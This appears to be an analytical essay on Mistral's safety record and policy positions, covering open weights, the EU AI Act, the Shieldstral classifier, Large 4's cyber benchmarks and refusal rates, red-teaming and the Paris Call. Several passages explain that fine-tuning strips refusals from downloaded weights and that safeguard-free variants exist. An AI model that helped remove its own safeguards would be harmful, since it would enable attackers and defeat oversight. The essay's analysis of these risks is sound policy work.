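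Mensch's remaining argument is that defenders need the same tools as attackers and should own them. An army does benefit from being able to search its own code privately, but it has to find and repair every flaw and install each repair on every machine, while an intruder may need only one flaw that the army missed.

### Do open weights make AI safer?

Mensch told TIME in May 2024 that he saw no risk in releasing models: "I only see benefits." When the interviewer asked whether he could imagine building a model and deciding not to release it, he answered, "Not in the foreseeable future." He pointed to software, arguing that operating systems and security tools have become safer because anyone can inspect them.

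Some of this carries over to AI. Outside researchers can test an open-weight model for as long as they like without asking its developer, study its internal workings, and be sure that nobody has quietly replaced it with another version. Customers of a proprietary model have to trust the developer for all of these things.

But a trillion weights are much harder to read than source code, and Mistral withholds its training data, which an inspector would also want. Mensch told TIME that he would "really love" to be more transparent about data, but that a small company has to protect its methods of selecting and treating data because they are "the only thing we have".

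Fixing flaws after release is a bigger problem. When somebody finds a hole in an open-source operating system, its maintainers publish a fix and users install it to protect themselves. But a person who wants a model's help with an attack will not install an update that makes it refuse, and fine-tuning can remove any refusals the original version had. Mistral cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and could also have withdrawn it after release.

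Mensch's other reason for openness is political. "We are facing too much concentration of power in artificial intelligence," he told the Delhi summit, as quoted in European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?*. He did not want "three or four enormous companies" to own both the technology and people's access to information. The American limits on Anthropic's models followed in June. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) stresses that users outside the United States received no warning of them.

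That episode is good evidence for his position. But a government would need the same ability to cut off access that was used against European customers if a model turned out to be dangerous, and open weights give that ability up. People who mainly fear abuse by Washington or by a few large companies will want it gone, while those more worried about a terrorist group with a capable model will want to keep it, even if they don't entirely trust whoever holds it.

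Developers could release the weights of most models and withhold those that pass a certain level of skill in biology or hacking. Mistral withheld the weights of some flagship models in 2024 and 2025 for commercial reasons, so it has experience running a business that way. In his answer to TIME, Mensch ruled out withholding weights for safety, though models were much weaker then.

### Do warnings of catastrophe help the big companies?

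In June 2026 Mensch accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "fear marketing". He argued in franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) that they were asking for regulation to stop competitors from catching up. A safety evaluation or a team of lawyers costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so a rule that OpenAI can easily afford to follow could put a newcomer out of business.

Daily Sabah reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, and the French AI researcher Yann LeCun have made similar accusations. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just filed preliminary paperwork to go public, and the academic Gary Marcus said their talk of a slowdown sounded like "pre-IPO marketing".

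Critics disagree, however, about how talk of extinction affects regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* also describes such talk as a tactic, but connects it with weaker regulation. Ursula von der Leyen repeated the companies' warning in September 2023 and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that large AI companies had designed in the United States. If the warnings lead to voluntary promises, they don't burden Mistral in the way Mensch describes.

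A company's motive is also weak evidence about whether its warning is true. Mensch has a financial interest in the opposite conclusion, since Mistral's business depends on customers and governments being comfortable with downloadable models. Actions that go against the speaker's own interests are better evidence than statements. OpenAI gave up sales and let its competitors gain ground when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, although a company preparing to sell shares might also value a reputation for caution.

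Resignations are open to the same doubts. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, said AI labs were "gambling with our lives". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at Inria in Paris, was unimpressed. He told Cerf (2026), in the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that young employees who resign know they will attract attention and already have their stock options. Jordan also calls superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, a "science-fiction term". He is a useful ally for Mensch because, unlike Mensch, he does not run a competitor to OpenAI, but his comments on Coxon are about character and do not answer the warning.

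### The campaign over the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Mensch says it began as a product safety law, the approach he favours, but that lobbying added rules for the technology itself, including compulsory evaluations. By November 2023 negotiators were considering duties for "foundation models", the general-purpose models that other companies build on. Mistral sold little else, so these duties mattered more to it than to a company that also had a search engine or an office suite.

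Mensch answered with the comparison to C. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, arguing that nothing in the models' behaviour justified a new framework. He was campaigning in public while also advising the government on the subject as a member of the French prime minister's committee on generative AI. Cédric O, France's former minister of state for digital affairs, advised Mistral, and TIME calls him one of its co-founders. His background could give the seven-month-old company access to officials that few companies its age had. O warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral.

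The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023, and Mistral launched Mixtral two days later. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) used the launch to illustrate its argument that the Act lacked mandatory basic safety standards and had no good way to handle capable open-source models.

Mensch lost on the principle, because the final Act does regulate models. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most capable ones, called systemic-risk models, have extra safety duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Mensch did better on the details, since models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk, and the threshold spares small developers the heaviest obligations.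 The threshold also weakens the claim that safety rules must favour the largest companies, because it shows that legislators can write rules that apply only above a certain size.

In February 2024 Mistral put its new proprietary flagship model on Microsoft's cloud. According to Fortune (2025), critics said the partnership showed that Mistral had abandoned its open-source principles. Mensch told TIME that nothing had changed and that Mistral had always planned to sell some premium features alongside its open models. That may be true, but his campaign had presented Mistral as a young company building tools for everyone, and within three months its best model was available only as a paid service.

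He also stopped describing the Act as a threat. In the same TIME interview, five months after the deal, he said that its constraints were ones "that we already meet", because Mistral already documented and evaluated its models. This is hard to reconcile with O's warning, unless the final text was much milder than the one O feared or O had exaggerated. In March 2025 Mensch said that the Act may have come too early and focused too much on technology, but was "in a workable state". *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he now considered Europe's fragmented market a bigger problem.

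In a 2026 policy paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, Mistral asked the EU to simplify its rules and to hold back new ones until companies know how to follow them. It wants common templates for the paperwork under the AI Act and the EU's data laws, a single platform for reporting serious incidents, and exemptions for companies that already meet an equivalent duty under another law. It also wants developers of general-purpose models to be able to test them in regulatory "sandboxes", where companies try out products under official supervision.

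Most of these changes would save work without lowering any safety standard. The exception is a proposal that new rules should apply only once the EU has published the accompanying standards and guidelines. Companies can reasonably ask what a law requires before they have to obey it, but officials often publish such guidance late, and each delay would then postpone the law too, however quickly the models improved in the meantime.

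## What does Mistral do about safety in practice?

Mistral released its first model in 2023 without a safety filter. It has since built moderation tools for its customers and trained its latest flagship, Large 4, to refuse most requests for help with cyberattacks. In November 2026 it signed an international declaration on testing and disclosure. These measures mostly protect people who use a model through a carefully run service, and do much less to stop someone who downloads the weights to misuse them.

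### A model without a filter

Mistral published Mistral 7B in September 2023 by posting a torrent link on Twitter. A torrent lets people copy a file from one another's computers, so nobody can withdraw it by shutting down a single server. Mistral also offered a version fine-tuned for chat to show how easily others could adapt the model (Mistral, 2023). In its announcement, Mistral said that Mistral 7B had no "moderation mechanism", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI competitor Mistral brings open-source language models back to the forefront*.

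Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled a list of 178 questions with the model's answers. Using this list and its own tests, 404 Media reported in *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* that the model would readily discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing, how to bring back Jim Crow-style discrimination, and how to kill one's wife.

The list shows the model would answer such questions, but it does not include a refusal rate to compare with other models. The answers also differ in how much harm they could do. The bomb-making instructions that Sifted reported might give a reader new abilities, while a speech in favour of ethnic cleansing, though repellent, does not.

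Mensch thought Mistral should supply tools for setting limits on its models. Mistral announced a moderation service for developers on 7 November 2024, more than 13 months after the model came out.

### How Shieldstral works

Mistral followed with a more ambitious tool, Shieldstral, on 4 August 2026. It is a classifier, a model that judges content instead of writing it. A company can place it between a chatbot and its users to check both questions and answers. It has 3 billion parameters and runs on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and anyone can download it under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

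Most such filters come with a fixed list of forbidden subjects. That causes trouble because a security company's researchers need to discuss material that a mental health service would want to block. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a more flexible method:

1. The company writes its rule as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and states how strict the filter should be.
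2. Shieldstral reads the question together with the text or image.
3. It calculates one score for the answer "yes" and another for "no".
4. It converts these into a single number between 0 and 1. Above 0.5 counts as a violation, unless the company chooses a different cut-off.

With $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$ for the two scores, the final number is:

$$s=\frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}}+e^{z_{no}}}$$

Scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", for instance, give 0.88.

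The team trained Shieldstral on about 54 million examples. For 4.4 million of them, another language model rewrote harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. This teaches the filter to apply the rule it is given instead of flagging anything unpleasant. For example, the filter should answer "no" when asked whether a passage about a kidnapping contains physical violence.

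Calvi and colleagues compared Shieldstral with ten other filters on 16 public benchmarks. They also wrote a test of rules that were not in the training data. They report F1, a score that is high only if a filter catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

| Test | Shieldstral | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 84.9% | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, 84.9% |
| Images, with or without text | 83.8% | OmniGuard, 77.6% |
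| Unfamiliar rules | 91.3% | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, 94.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B has almost seven times as many parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Shieldstral should be much cheaper to run for a similar result. Mistral ran all these tests on its own product, though most of the benchmarks came from outside the company. One of them, XSTest, came from a group led by Röttger, who had compiled the list of Mistral 7B's answers. Mistral built the test of unfamiliar rules using different categories and language models from those behind the training data, which makes it harder for Shieldstral to do well through memorization alone.

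During development, the model trained with the combination of methods that the team chose for the final version caught 85.7% of violations, and 92% of its alarms were correct. A service relying on it alone would miss about one violation in seven under those conditions. Before safety training, the underlying model flagged none.

But Shieldstral works only where somebody chooses to run it. A bank has good reasons to do so, while someone who downloads Large 4 to attack a company's network can leave the filter out. The only safeguards left are then the refusals that Mistral trained into Large 4.

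### What Large 4 does for defenders, and what it refuses

Mistral promotes Large 4 to people who defend computer networks. The model scores 51% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which measures how well a model finds software vulnerabilities, reproduces them to prove they are real, and repairs them without breaking the program. *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (LeMagIT, 2026) concludes that Artificial Analysis's revised results support Mistral's cybersecurity claims but also expose the model's weaknesses in programming.

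Mistral goes a little too far when it writes that Large 4 leads open-weight benchmarks in defensive security. Its own chart has two Chinese open-weight models ahead on the Cyber Index. The same announcement gives refusal rates for harmful cyber requests, but for a different set of rivals:

| Model | Cyber Index | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | – |
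| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | – | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 51% |

Large 4 refuses more than the other models Mistral measured, but the two that beat it on skill are missing from the refusal comparison.

The preview version had already done well on individual tests, solving 93% of the 40 security-competition exercises in Cybench. It also scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that requires triggering a known flaw in open-source code and then repairing it. Mistral says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero there because they refused the task. GPT-6 Astra has the skill, having broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network when its safeguards were off, so the ranking depends on whether a model refuses as well as on its ability.

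Mistral has a good argument for that willingness. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it, and a refusal stops them at this first step. But attackers also need to prove that the flaw is real. The model has to infer a user's intentions from the request, and honest and dishonest users can make the same one.

The exact refusal rate, 96.6%, is an average over the cyber-related prompts in three public tests. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests that someone might type into a chatbot, while AgentHarm contains harmful tasks that take several steps and require tools. Mistral's chart doesn't give separate results or the number of prompts. If each test counts equally, two perfect scores and one of 90% would produce about the same average. The 90% would be more worrying on AgentHarm, because an agent that carries out an attack is more useful to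 a criminal than a chatbot that describes one.

An average refusal rate of 96.6% also means that Large 4 did not refuse about one harmful request in 29. That would be a respectable result for an ordinary chatbot, especially since the rate rose slightly from the preview's 95% while the model became more capable.

### Why the refusal rate says little about a modified copy

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse requests while leaving most of its hacking ability intact, because the two come from different parts of its training.

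Before releasing the model's weights, Mistral gave selected testers a version "with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that Orange Cyberdefense, the security business of the French telecoms company Orange, has early access to another variant. Mistral optimised this one for analysing vulnerabilities, responding to incidents and running penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that look for weaknesses.

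Both uses are legitimate, but the 96.6% figure describes only one version of the model, and a modified copy might refuse almost nothing. The model's score on capability tests is a better guide to what a modified copy could do, but it isn't an upper limit, because fine-tuning can add abilities as well as remove refusals.

Mistral presents this freedom as an advantage, arguing that security teams should be able to work under their own policies and that losing access to a model during an incident is itself a security risk. That is a strong reason to give a company like Orange its own copy, but a weaker one for giving everybody a copy, since Mistral could supply vetted defenders under contract with private copies that are just as independent of its servers. Small security teams and independent researchers would lose most under that arrangement, because they are the least likely to get a contract.

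### Who tested Large 4 before its release?

In the three weeks between the preview and the release of the weights, security companies, "vetted partners" and state authorities tested the model for problems (red-teaming). Mistral gave them a version with reduced moderation, which was sensible because that version is closer to what a fine-tuned copy could do than the public one is.

However, Mistral was still training the model while the testers worked, so they may not have examined the released version. When Mistral announced the weights, it described the security companies' work as testing the model's strengths in reproducing and patching vulnerabilities. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, reported that Large 4 found flaws in source code about as often as other leading models, at an attractive cost. This finding is useful to a buyer, but it does not show how much the model would help an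 attacker, or what result would have led Mistral to keep the weights private.

Some developers answer that last question in advance with a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the results that would delay or stop a release. Mistral published about 80 blog posts between September 2023 and late August 2026. Two announce moderation tools, and none of the titles mentions a safety framework or a risk assessment. Titles are weak evidence, and Mistral could have published a framework elsewhere or shared one only with regulators. But customers won't find out from its main announcements which results would lead Mistral to delay or stop a release.

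The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives the company 0 on whether it tells users that their data helps to build its models. Mistral's terms of service do cover this, allowing it to train on data from free, Pro and Student users unless they opt out, and on data that its automated moderation flags. The score concerns a narrow privacy question and does not measure how dangerous the models are. The terms are more informative about safety because they show that Mistral screens some activity on its own services, which it cannot do for downloaded copies of its models.

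### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, eleven days after the weights came out, Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by Macron. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

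The signatories agreed to work on common methods for testing advanced models. The risks they named were misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "loss of control" over models that act on their own. Mistral signed this text, which treats loss of control as a risk to manage, one month after Mensch played down apocalyptic risks on French radio.

Developers also promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will set up internal reporting lines that protect researchers, and keep the means to shut down any model operations "within their control", which for Mistral excludes every downloaded copy of its models.

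The commitment on open weights is much vaguer. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. That risk is the main weakness of Large 4's refusals, but the developers did not agree on any action to reduce it.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration cannot be enforced, and Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The wording supports these criticisms, as it contains no deadlines or penalties. However, the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and outsiders can check whether they do. Mistral could start with what the security companies and state authorities found in October.

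The declaration also commits signatories to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For a company in Paris, the most important rules of that kind come from the EU.

### Does Large 4 count as a systemic-risk model?

The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk applies above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. Researchers commonly estimate a model's total, $C$, from the number of active parameters, $N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$:

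$$C\approx 6\times N\times D$$

The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It takes about four more to work out how the parameter should change. With Large 4's 49 billion active parameters, the model reaches the threshold at:

$$D=\frac{10^{25}}{6\times 49\times 10^{9}}\approx 3.4\times 10^{13}$$

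That is about 34 trillion tokens, whereas a model of the same size that used all 1.05 trillion parameters for every token would reach the threshold after 1.6 trillion. The mixture-of-experts design therefore lets a developer build a much larger model before the presumption applies.

Mistral had enough hardware to exceed the threshold. If each of its 3,800 chips performed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second, a reasonable assumption for chips of this generation, together they would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 30 days. The Act counts all of a model's training, so the reinforcement learning in October adds to the total. Large 4 could easily be above the threshold, but the number of chips isn't enough to confirm this without the length of time they ran. The technical report that Mistral has promised could settle the question if it includes the total training compute.

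The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it for serious dangers, reduce those it finds, and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of 2025 gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the code's rules on who is responsible for risk inside a company. A developer that follows the code for such a model must divide up the work of overseeing risks, owning them, monitoring them and checking that the whole arrangement works. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe the division of work in a written Safety and Security Framework, whether or not that framework is made public.

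Large 4's licence probably won't exempt Mistral from any of the Act's paperwork. The open-source exemption requires a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model, and Large 4's restricts hosting companies. Large 3, under Apache 2.0, has a much better claim to the exemption. If training Large 4 took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the exemption would not apply under any licence.
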